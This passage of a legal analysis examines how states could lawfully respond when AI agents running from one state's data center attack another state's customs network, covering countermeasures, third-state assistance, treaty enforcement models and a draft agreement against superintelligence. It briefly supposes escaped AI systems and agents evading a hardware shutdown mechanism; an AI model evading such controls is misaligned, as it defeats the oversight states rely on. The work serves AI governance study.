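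A middle position would let C help only when A breaches a duty it owes to all states. Schmitt and Watts attribute this view to the lawyer Przemysław Roguski, who has also discussed whether states share a duty to protect the "public core of the internet". If they do, C might be allowed to take countermeasures when agents attack the systems that direct traffic across the whole internet. An attack on B's customs network would probably not qualify. Jackson and Paddeu think it would be more coherent to recognize more duties owed to all states, and countermeasures to enforce them, than to let an injured state's request create the right to act.

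### Helping B take its own countermeasure

C can do a lot to help B without entering A's network. With B's permission, C's engineers can work inside B's customs system, remove the agents and block their traffic. This breaches no duty to A, so C needs no legal excuse. In 2015, a UN expert group agreed on voluntary norms under which states should respond to appropriate requests for help when an attack hits another state's critical infrastructure.

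It is harder to say how far C may help B carry out a countermeasure in A. Canada accepts that allies may provide technical or legal assistance if the injured state asks, as long as that state alone decides how to respond. The main legal limit is Article 16, which makes a state responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if:

- it knows the circumstances of the wrongful act;
- the act would also be wrongful if the assisting state committed it.

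The help must also have a clear link to the wrongful act, so general cooperation between allies is not enough. The assisting state is responsible for its own help, not for the whole operation. The International Court of Justice treated the rule on assistance as customary law in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia.

If B's countermeasure meets every condition, it is not wrongful, so C seems to have no wrongful act to assist. Jackson and Paddeu find this view plausible but raise two doubts. Many governments think the law tolerates countermeasures but does not encourage them. The right to take them also seems personal to the injured state. Jackson and Paddeu borrow an example from the criminal law scholar Douglas Husak, in which a mother diverts a runaway train from her daughter and kills two other children. Even if the law tolerates what she did, a stranger may have no right to help her.

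The first view fits the text better, because Article 16 requires a wrongful act and a valid countermeasure is not wrongful under Article 22. The doubts about helping are reasons for states to adopt a stricter rule, but they do not meet the current rule's requirement of a wrongful act.

The Tallinn experts were divided as well, according to Schmitt and Watts. Some saw no difference between carrying out a countermeasure and helping to make it possible. Others would allow help unless the help itself breached a duty to the target state. A third group would allow help whenever the countermeasure was lawful.

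The second group's condition matters because C has its own duties to A. Suppose C and A have a defence treaty under which they exchange technical secrets and promise not to share them. If C tells B about a weakness in A's network that it learned of through this exchange, C breaks the treaty, even if B never uses the information. B's right to take countermeasures does not excuse C.

| C's help | C's likely position |
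|---|---|
| General cyber training for B's staff | Lawful |
| Information or software that C obtained without breaching a duty to A | Probably lawful if B's countermeasure is lawful |
| Secrets that A shared under a confidentiality treaty | Breach of the treaty |
| Use of access that C already has inside A's network | Probably a breach on the French view of sovereignty; disputed otherwise |
| Staff under B's exclusive control | Law treats their conduct as B's alone |
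| Staff who run the operation together with B's | Breach by C, if the operation would breach a duty C owes to A |

### Lending staff or running a joint operation

Under Article 6, if C places a government unit at B's disposal and the unit exercises B's governmental authority, its conduct counts as B's. French and Spanish judges who sit in Andorra's courts, for example, act for Andorra. In principle, C could lend B a team of cyber specialists in the same way, and B's right to take countermeasures would cover the team's actions.

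The condition is strict because the team must work within B's government and under B's exclusive direction. States rarely give up all control over military personnel they lend. If C's specialists stay at their own headquarters and need their own commander's approval to act, their conduct is still attributable to C. Jackson and Paddeu also doubt that a target state would accept that a powerful country was not responsible for a hostile operation by its own unit.

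C also risks having its help treated as joint action. Jackson and Paddeu suggest that an operation may count as the conduct of both states if each makes an "essential and concerted" contribution. C would then need its own excuse, which it lacks. The line between assistance and joint action is imprecise, which is a particular problem in the invented case because B cannot disconnect the data center without C's technology. C's contribution is therefore essential, and its best defence is that the two states did not act in concert.

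B could avoid some of these difficulties by hiring a private company, perhaps one based in C. Jackson and Paddeu accept that an injured state may use a contractor for a countermeasure. The company has no duty of its own to respect A's sovereignty, and if it acts on B's instructions, its conduct is legally attributable to B. But if C's government secretly directed the company, A could attribute the operation to C as well.

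### The invented case run three ways

Suppose A has received B's evidence and demand but has ignored both for three days.

**C acts alone.** C disconnects the data center without hearing from B. A has breached a duty to B, but C has no right to respond to that breach. Kaljulaid's speech did not mention a request from the victim, but Costa Rica and New Zealand both require one when the victim is the only state with a right to respond. B may have reasons to wait, such as promising talks with A. The Commission's 2000 draft required a request even for third-party countermeasures if one state was the main victim, partly to keep other states out of a dispute that the two sides wanted to settle.

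C might claim to be an injured state because it has lent B money to replace the lost customs revenue. According to a 2023 press report that Jackson and Paddeu cite, the United States made a similar argument about allies that had financed Ukraine, describing them as "specially affected" by Russia's aggression. That argument would be weaker for C, because a state can be specially affected only by the breach of a duty owed to a group of states or to all states. If C kept the data center offline for ten days, it would owe A about $50 million, and A could take countermeasures against C.

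**C acts at B's request.** The operation is the same, but B has asked for it in writing. B should make the request before C acts, since El Salvador's late request did not help the United States. If the law allowed collective countermeasures, C would presumably have to meet the same conditions as B, as New Zealand says. C would compare the harm to A with B's losses of $40 million a day, and stop if A complied or B withdrew its request.

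As the law stands, C would probably still commit a breach. Its chances in a dispute may depend partly on A's past position on collective countermeasures. If A had supported them, as Estonia and Costa Rica have, A would find it awkward to deny C's right to take one. If A had consistently rejected them, as France has, C would have to persuade a court to recognize a right that few states have endorsed.

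B's legal risk would be smaller, even though it asked for the operation and might supply the target's network addresses. Article 16 applies only if the act would also be wrongful for the assisting state, and B could lawfully have disconnected the data center itself. C might therefore be the only state that owes A compensation. Before agreeing, C could ask B to promise to cover that cost.

**B acts with C's tools.** C gives B a program that can disconnect the data center and shows B's engineers how to use it. B's ministers decide whether and when to act, and B's staff run the program from B's territory. This is the safest way for C to help with a countermeasure. It is safer still if C builds the program without using A's secrets and finishes its work before the operation begins.

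If the tool is an AI agent that runs on C's servers and needs instructions from C's engineers during the operation, C could not easily claim that it had merely lent the tool to B. C would do better to give B a copy that B can run and stop without C.

C's responsibility also depends on what it knows. If B is wrong about A's breach, B is responsible even if its mistake was honest. C may avoid responsibility under Article 16 if it did not know the facts that made B's operation wrongful. C would not have that protection if it had carried out the disconnection itself.

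B might also use the tool to overheat the chips, causing $800 million of damage. That would probably be a use of force, which cannot be excused as a countermeasure. If C knew of the plan, it would share responsibility for what its help caused, though not necessarily for the full $800 million. C can reduce this risk by supplying software that can cut the network connection but not control the power or cooling.

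## Enforcement under a future AI treaty

Under general international law, B has to rely on a contested duty, and C probably cannot act on B's behalf. A treaty on dangerous AI could solve both problems by defining the duty and what other parties may do when a state breaks it. It could also take away B's right to countermeasures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft of such a treaty, with notes on the arms control agreements it borrows from.

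Suppose A, B and C have joined a simpler treaty, which requires each party to stop an escaped AI system within 24 hours of a warning from another party. A ignores B's warning. What B may do next depends on the treaty's enforcement rules.

### How a treaty displaces countermeasures

Under Article 55, the Articles on State Responsibility do not apply to the extent that special rules govern the same question. States can therefore agree not to answer breaches of their treaty with countermeasures. The International Law Commission gave the EU treaties as an example, because they have their own system of enforcement. In 1996 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Britain for refusing to license exports of live sheep to Spain. Britain believed that Spanish slaughterhouses were breaking EU rules on animal welfare, but the court held that this did not entitle Britain to take its own corrective measures.

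A treaty that only offers a complaints procedure might not displace the general rules on countermeasures. According to the Commission's commentary on Article 55, a special rule displaces a general one only if the two actually conflict or the parties intended to exclude the general rule.

Even if the treaty leaves countermeasures available, Article 50(2)(a) requires B to keep following any dispute settlement procedure that covers its dispute with A, including the dispute over B's own countermeasure. So B may not boycott the treaty's tribunal on the ground that A broke the treaty first. The International Court of Justice explained why in 1972, after India had stopped Pakistani aircraft from flying over its territory. India argued that Pakistan could not use the relevant treaties' complaints procedure because India had suspended those treaties. The Court replied that one purpose of such a procedure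 might be to test whether a suspension was valid.

The idea of a treaty system with its own complete set of remedies comes from the Tehran hostages case. Iran refused to take part but complained in letters to the Court about 25 years of American interference. The Court held in 1980 that even proven abuses by American diplomats would not have justified seizing them. It called diplomatic law a "self-contained régime" because that law already allowed Iran to expel the diplomats or break off relations.

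Few special legal systems are fully self-contained. According to the International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), general international law still fills their gaps, and no special rule can displace a peremptory norm.

Even if the treaty excluded countermeasures, state B might argue that it could still take them because state A had also breached its customary duty of due diligence, which the treaty did not mention. A could cite the remark in the Nicaragua judgment that a state should generally not bring a claim under custom if a treaty already provides a way to settle it. The drafters could avoid this argument by stating whether the treaty's remedies also replace those for breaches of custom.

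### When the treaty's own system fails

The general law applies again if a special system fails. The International Law Commission would consider a system to have failed if it had "no reasonable prospect" of achieving its purpose. Possible signs are persistent violations, institutions that do not do their job and the withdrawal of essential parties. Whether a system has failed depends mainly on how one interprets its founding treaty.

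B could not easily use this test in an emergency, because it concerns the system as a whole and a single blocked decision would probably not be enough. Article 52(4) might help B more, because it restores the right to countermeasures if A does not carry out a settlement procedure in good faith, for example by refusing to appoint an arbitrator. But if the treaty gave A a veto, A could argue that using it was not bad faith.

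### The World Trade Organization

WTO members may not decide for themselves that another member has broken the trade rules and then retaliate. The World Trade Organization's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* sets out these steps:

1. The complaining state requests consultations, which normally last up to 60 days.
2. A panel hears the case. The members should adopt its report within nine months of the panel's creation, or 12 months if there is an appeal.
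3. The losing state gets a reasonable time to comply, usually no more than 15 months.
4. If it still has not complied, the complaining state asks to suspend trade benefits. An arbitrator can set the amount within 60 days.

WTO members can refuse a complaining state's request to suspend obligations only by consensus, so that state can block a refusal. But the suspension may not exceed the trade harm caused by the breach. Tijmes, in *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations*, finds that in WTO decisions, compliance is the general purpose of retaliation, but restoring the balance of benefits carries more weight in setting its level. A state that can bear the cost may therefore continue its breach. The EU, for example, kept its ban on hormone-treated beef after the United States won permission in 1999 to retaliate by $116.8 million a year.

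This limit would not hinder B, since retaliation worth $40 million a day would be eight times what a disconnection costs A. The delay would be a much bigger problem. If every step took as long as the rules allow, the process would last about 31 months, during which B would lose nearly $38 billion. WTO remedies generally do not compensate for past losses.

A losing state can also block the system completely by appealing, because members cannot adopt a panel report during an appeal and the Appellate Body still cannot hear any. The EU, China, Japan and others have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. In 2021 the EU gave itself the power to retaliate against a state that blocks a case by appealing and will not accept arbitration. Zdravković, a law professor at the University of Niš, suggests a smaller change. While litigation is blocked, he would let a complaining state request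 retaliation without first litigating whether the losing state has complied.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on inspection and collective pressure. A party that suspects another of cheating can have the treaty's Executive Council request an explanation, which is due within ten days. It can also demand a short-notice challenge inspection of any site in the other state. The Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Although these inspections are hard to block, no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

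The conference of all parties may suspend the treaty rights of a state that does not correct a violation. In serious cases, it may recommend collective measures "in conformity with international law" and refer the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. A recommendation does not oblige anyone to act or excuse an unlawful act, so a party that froze the violator's assets in breach of a treaty would still need a defence.

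The conference can act if two thirds of those voting agree, and no state has a veto. It was still slow to act against Syria. Syrian aircraft dropped chemical weapons on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. In April 2020, the treaty organization's investigators identified the Syrian air force as responsible, and the conference suspended Syria's voting rights a year later. It recommended export restrictions in November 2023. Russia used its veto in the Security Council in 2017 to end a joint investigation by the UN and the treaty organization.

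The inspection rule is the part of this model that would help B most. Inspectors could be at A's data center within days, and A's allies on the council would need a large majority to stop them. The penalties would help much less, because taking away A's vote would not stop the agents.

### Nuclear safeguards

Inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They report suspected violations to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors, which can find a state in breach by majority vote. The Board can withdraw the agency's own assistance, but for stronger measures it must refer the case to the Security Council.

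The Security Council can move quickly when its permanent members agree. It imposed a trade embargo on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. Nuclear cases have taken longer. The IAEA Board reported North Korea to the Council in April 1993, but the Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon. Iran's hidden enrichment plant became public in August 2002, but the Board did not refer the case to the Council until February 2006, and the first sanctions followed that December. In June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day without the Council's approval.

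The veto would be a particular problem for AI, because the United States and China host most of the leading developers and both are permanent members of the Security Council. The Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows one way to avoid this problem. UN sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member could use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to prevent them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, although Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. Under an AI treaty, a shutdown order could similarly stand unless the responsible body voted to cancel it.

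| System | Strongest response | Speed | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization | Suspension of trade benefits equal to the harm | About 31 months if every step takes the time allowed | An appeal that nobody can hear |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Loss of treaty rights, recommended measures, referral to the UN | Inspectors within days; four years to suspend Syria's rights | A two-thirds vote in the conference, then a veto in the Security Council |
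| Nuclear safeguards | Sanctions or force ordered by the Security Council | Ten months from referral to sanctions for Iran, 13 years for North Korea | A veto in the Security Council |

### Suspending the treaty itself

B might also want to stop performing the AI treaty toward A. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this after a material breach, meaning an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has many parties, B can do this only if the breach specially affects it or radically changes every party's position. The other parties can also agree unanimously to suspend the treaty or expel A from it.

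The right to suspend a treaty after a material breach belongs to the law of treaties, and the United Nations commentary on Article 56 confirms that the Articles on State Responsibility do not affect it. A countermeasure can respond to any breach, material or not. It can also affect an unrelated duty, whereas a state may suspend only the treaty that the other state broke. Suspension releases the state from the duty, while a countermeasure only excuses a breach of it. The suspending state must give three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency.

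Suspension would be a poor way to stop the agents. Suspending a treaty that limited AI training would free B to train larger systems, but it wouldn't shut down A's data center. Arms control has had the same problem. In February 2019 the United States suspended its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles, citing a material breach by Russia. Russia then suspended it too, and the United States withdrew that August, which ended the treaty's limits on both countries.

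### The 2025 draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, a level that 50 to 100 models had passed by mid-2025. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a facility open to international monitoring.

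The United States and China would make up the initial Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, so either could block a challenge inspection. If both approved one, inspectors would get access within 24 hours. The draft's approval rule is weaker than that of the chemical weapons treaty it draws on, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it.

A party accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could require the party to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

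Under the draft's Article XII, any party could take Protective Actions without waiting for such a recommendation. It would need "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or imminently intended to. The target could be a party, a non-party or a private group. Prohibited training without permission would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the acting state would not have to prove that the system would be dangerous.

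Protective Actions could include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the acting state would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It would also have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was gone. The draft rules out annexation, regime change and the use of Protective Actions as a pretext for wider military aims.

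The other parties could not retaliate for a Protective Action that met these requirements. Credible evidence might be enough under the draft to protect a party that bombed the wrong building by mistake, whereas under the general law of countermeasures B acts at its own risk even if its evidence is convincing. The Executive Council would review each action afterwards, but a finding against the acting state would presumably need consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against its own strike.

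Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so sanctions alone may be too slow. They acknowledge that similar agreements often leave the threat of force unstated. They prefer to state it because they expect clear consequences to deter violations better, and because written limits make abuse harder.

The draft would do little about the agents in the invented case. If the 20,000 chips in A's data center are H100s, they are 1,250 times the 16-chip limit, so monitors should already be there. But the company could lawfully run its existing models, and attacking B's customs system does not count as prohibited training. B could rely on Article XII only if the company was also training a forbidden system. In that case, even the draft's short deadlines might be too long. Running at half their peak speed, the H100s would reach the banned level of training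 compute in about 28 hours, before A had to acknowledge a complaint.

### Protective Actions and the UN Charter

The draft bases Protective Actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article requires an armed attack, though many governments also accept self-defence against an imminent one. A training run is neither, since it may produce a system that fails or that nobody uses as a weapon. Scher and colleagues would reply that a state cannot wait for a superintelligence to attack, because it might then be unable to respond. This is a serious argument for changing the law, but the parties to one treaty cannot change it for everyone. Under Article 103, their duties under the Charter prevail over those under any other agreement.

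Between the parties, consent is a better argument. Force that a state permits on its own territory does not breach the ban on force, and a party to the draft would have accepted Article XII in advance. Such advance consent has precedents. A 1960 treaty allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey to act to restore Cyprus's constitutional order, and Turkey cited it when it invaded the island in 1974. Lawyers still dispute whether the treaty permitted force. The African Union's founding treaty allows the organization to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, but only if the assembly of member states decides to do so. Under the AI draft, a single party could decide to bomb another, even if the other's current government objected.

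General consent given years earlier is therefore a weak basis for a military strike, but a much better one for a defined, non-forcible act such as a disconnection, because the ban on force does not apply to such acts.

The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite show that states sometimes act against dangerous programs. They provide less evidence that the law permits it.

| Precedent cited | Legal basis |
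|---|---|
| UN sanctions on Iran's nuclear program | Security Council decisions |
| Stuxnet, the code that damaged Iranian centrifuges | None offered, since no state has acknowledged it |
| Israeli and American strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Self-defence, which many states and lawyers rejected |
| Bombing of Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspections, 1998 | Earlier Security Council resolutions, on a reading that Russia and China rejected |

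An older case is less favourable to the draft. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

The legal argument for countermeasures is weakest against a state that never joined the treaty. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty cannot create obligations for a non-party without its consent. If such a state trained a banned model, it would not breach the treaty, so the parties could not cite the treaty to justify countermeasures. They could still refuse to sell it chips, unless another treaty required them to trade. If they bombed its data center without another legal basis, they would commit a wrongful act, and the state might claim self-defence.

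### Leaving an AI agreement

A host state could try to escape enforcement by leaving the agreement. The draft would let a party withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests, a formula taken from arms control treaties. It would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that time, it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. It would remain subject to Protective Actions after leaving.

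Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the Security Council's 2006 sanctions on North Korea, which had left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. But those sanctions were binding because North Korea was a UN member and the Council ordered them under the Charter. They did not include force. The case therefore shows that the Security Council can act against a state that has left a treaty, but not that the remaining parties can do so themselves.

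A state that has withdrawn from a treaty is in a different position from one that never joined. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawal ends a state's future duties but not its responsibility for earlier breaches, and a treaty may provide that certain duties continue. If a state had to remove its chips before the notice period ended and did not, it would have committed the breach while still a party, and the other parties could respond with non-forcible countermeasures even after it left. A clause that clearly allowed them to disconnect undeclared chips after withdrawal might also bind the state, because it accepted the clause when it joined, but the clause would not make an airstrike lawful.

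A shorter notice period for withdrawal would leave less time for enforcement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months. In his scenario, a non-signatory acquires enough chips to catch up with the leading signatories, which then need time to leave the agreement and stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months. His proposed period is shorter than that in most of the 86 agreements in an earlier study.

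Finke worries that a long notice period would trap responsible states while an outsider overtakes them, whereas Scher and colleagues worry that a party would leave to build superintelligence. Four months might be enough to secure the chips, since Scher and colleagues' draft gives parties 120 days to locate large clusters and move them to monitored sites. A treaty could combine the two proposals by allowing a party to leave after four months only if inspectors had confirmed that its chips were secure. But a state that wanted to leave because an outsider was catching up would hardly agree to give up its chips first.

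Even without an exit clause, a party could try to leave the treaty by claiming that circumstances had changed fundamentally, and Finke thinks that the rise of a capable non-signatory could be such a change. This claim would be hard to win. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that political change, falling profits and new environmental knowledge had ended the dam treaty, and said the plea should succeed only in exceptional cases. Finke also notes that great powers may have little reason to comply beyond their reputation, so a state determined to leave might ignore the rules.

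### Choosing an enforcement clause

An AI treaty could exclude countermeasures, keep them as a fallback, or authorize specific acts in advance. Suppose that in the invented case B warns A at noon on Monday. By the time A's 24 hours end at noon on Tuesday, B has lost $40 million.

If the treaty excludes countermeasures, B must take its complaint to the treaty's council. The timetable in the draft by Scher and colleagues would give A until Sunday to explain itself, and B would have lost $240 million by then. The council would still have to reach a decision, which a veto could prevent. Excluding countermeasures protects A from a mistaken or abusive operation and keeps other states out of the dispute. But states would be unwise to accept this exclusion unless the council could issue binding orders within hours and no single member could block them.

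As a fallback, the treaty could let B take countermeasures if the council had not acted within 48 hours of A's deadline. B could then disconnect the data center at noon on Thursday, after losing $120 million. It would have to prove only that the deadline had passed, not that the whole system had failed. The usual conditions would still apply, including proportionality and the ban on force. C could help B but could not disconnect the data center itself without legal risk, unless the treaty gave every party that right. Giving every party the right would be reasonable if the parties owed the duty to one another as a group.

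Authorization in advance would change more. Under Article 20 of the Articles on State Responsibility, A's consent would make the excuse of a countermeasure unnecessary. A could agree when it joined that a named party may disconnect a registered data center if two conditions are met:

- the treaty's technical staff have confirmed that the attack comes from there;
- A has missed its 24-hour deadline.

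If the staff needed six hours, C could act on Tuesday evening, when B had lost $50 million. C would not have to prove that B's injury gave C a right to respond, but it could do only what A had agreed to.

| Clause | Who may disconnect the data center | Earliest time | B's losses by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countermeasures excluded | Nobody, unless the council orders it | After Sunday noon, if no member blocks the decision | More than $240 million |
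| Countermeasures as a fallback | B, with C's help | Thursday noon | $120 million |
| Disconnection authorized in advance | The party named in the treaty, such as C | Tuesday evening | $50 million |

Authorizing a disconnection in advance suits a fast-moving AI system best, provided the treaty also keeps countermeasures as a fallback in case the technical staff cannot reach a decision. Governments may find this hard to accept because it would let other states disconnect their infrastructure. They might agree more readily if the power were mutual and the parties shared the cost of false alarms. A common fund could compensate the disconnected state for a mistake without a dispute over who was at fault.

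The parties could also build a shutdown mechanism into the hardware. Scher and colleagues describe chips that stop working unless several parties periodically renew their licences. If the treaty made renewal depend on compliance, B could refuse to renew the licence for A's chips without entering A's network or breaching any duty to A. The mechanism would have to be in place before an incident, and the agents might find a way around it.
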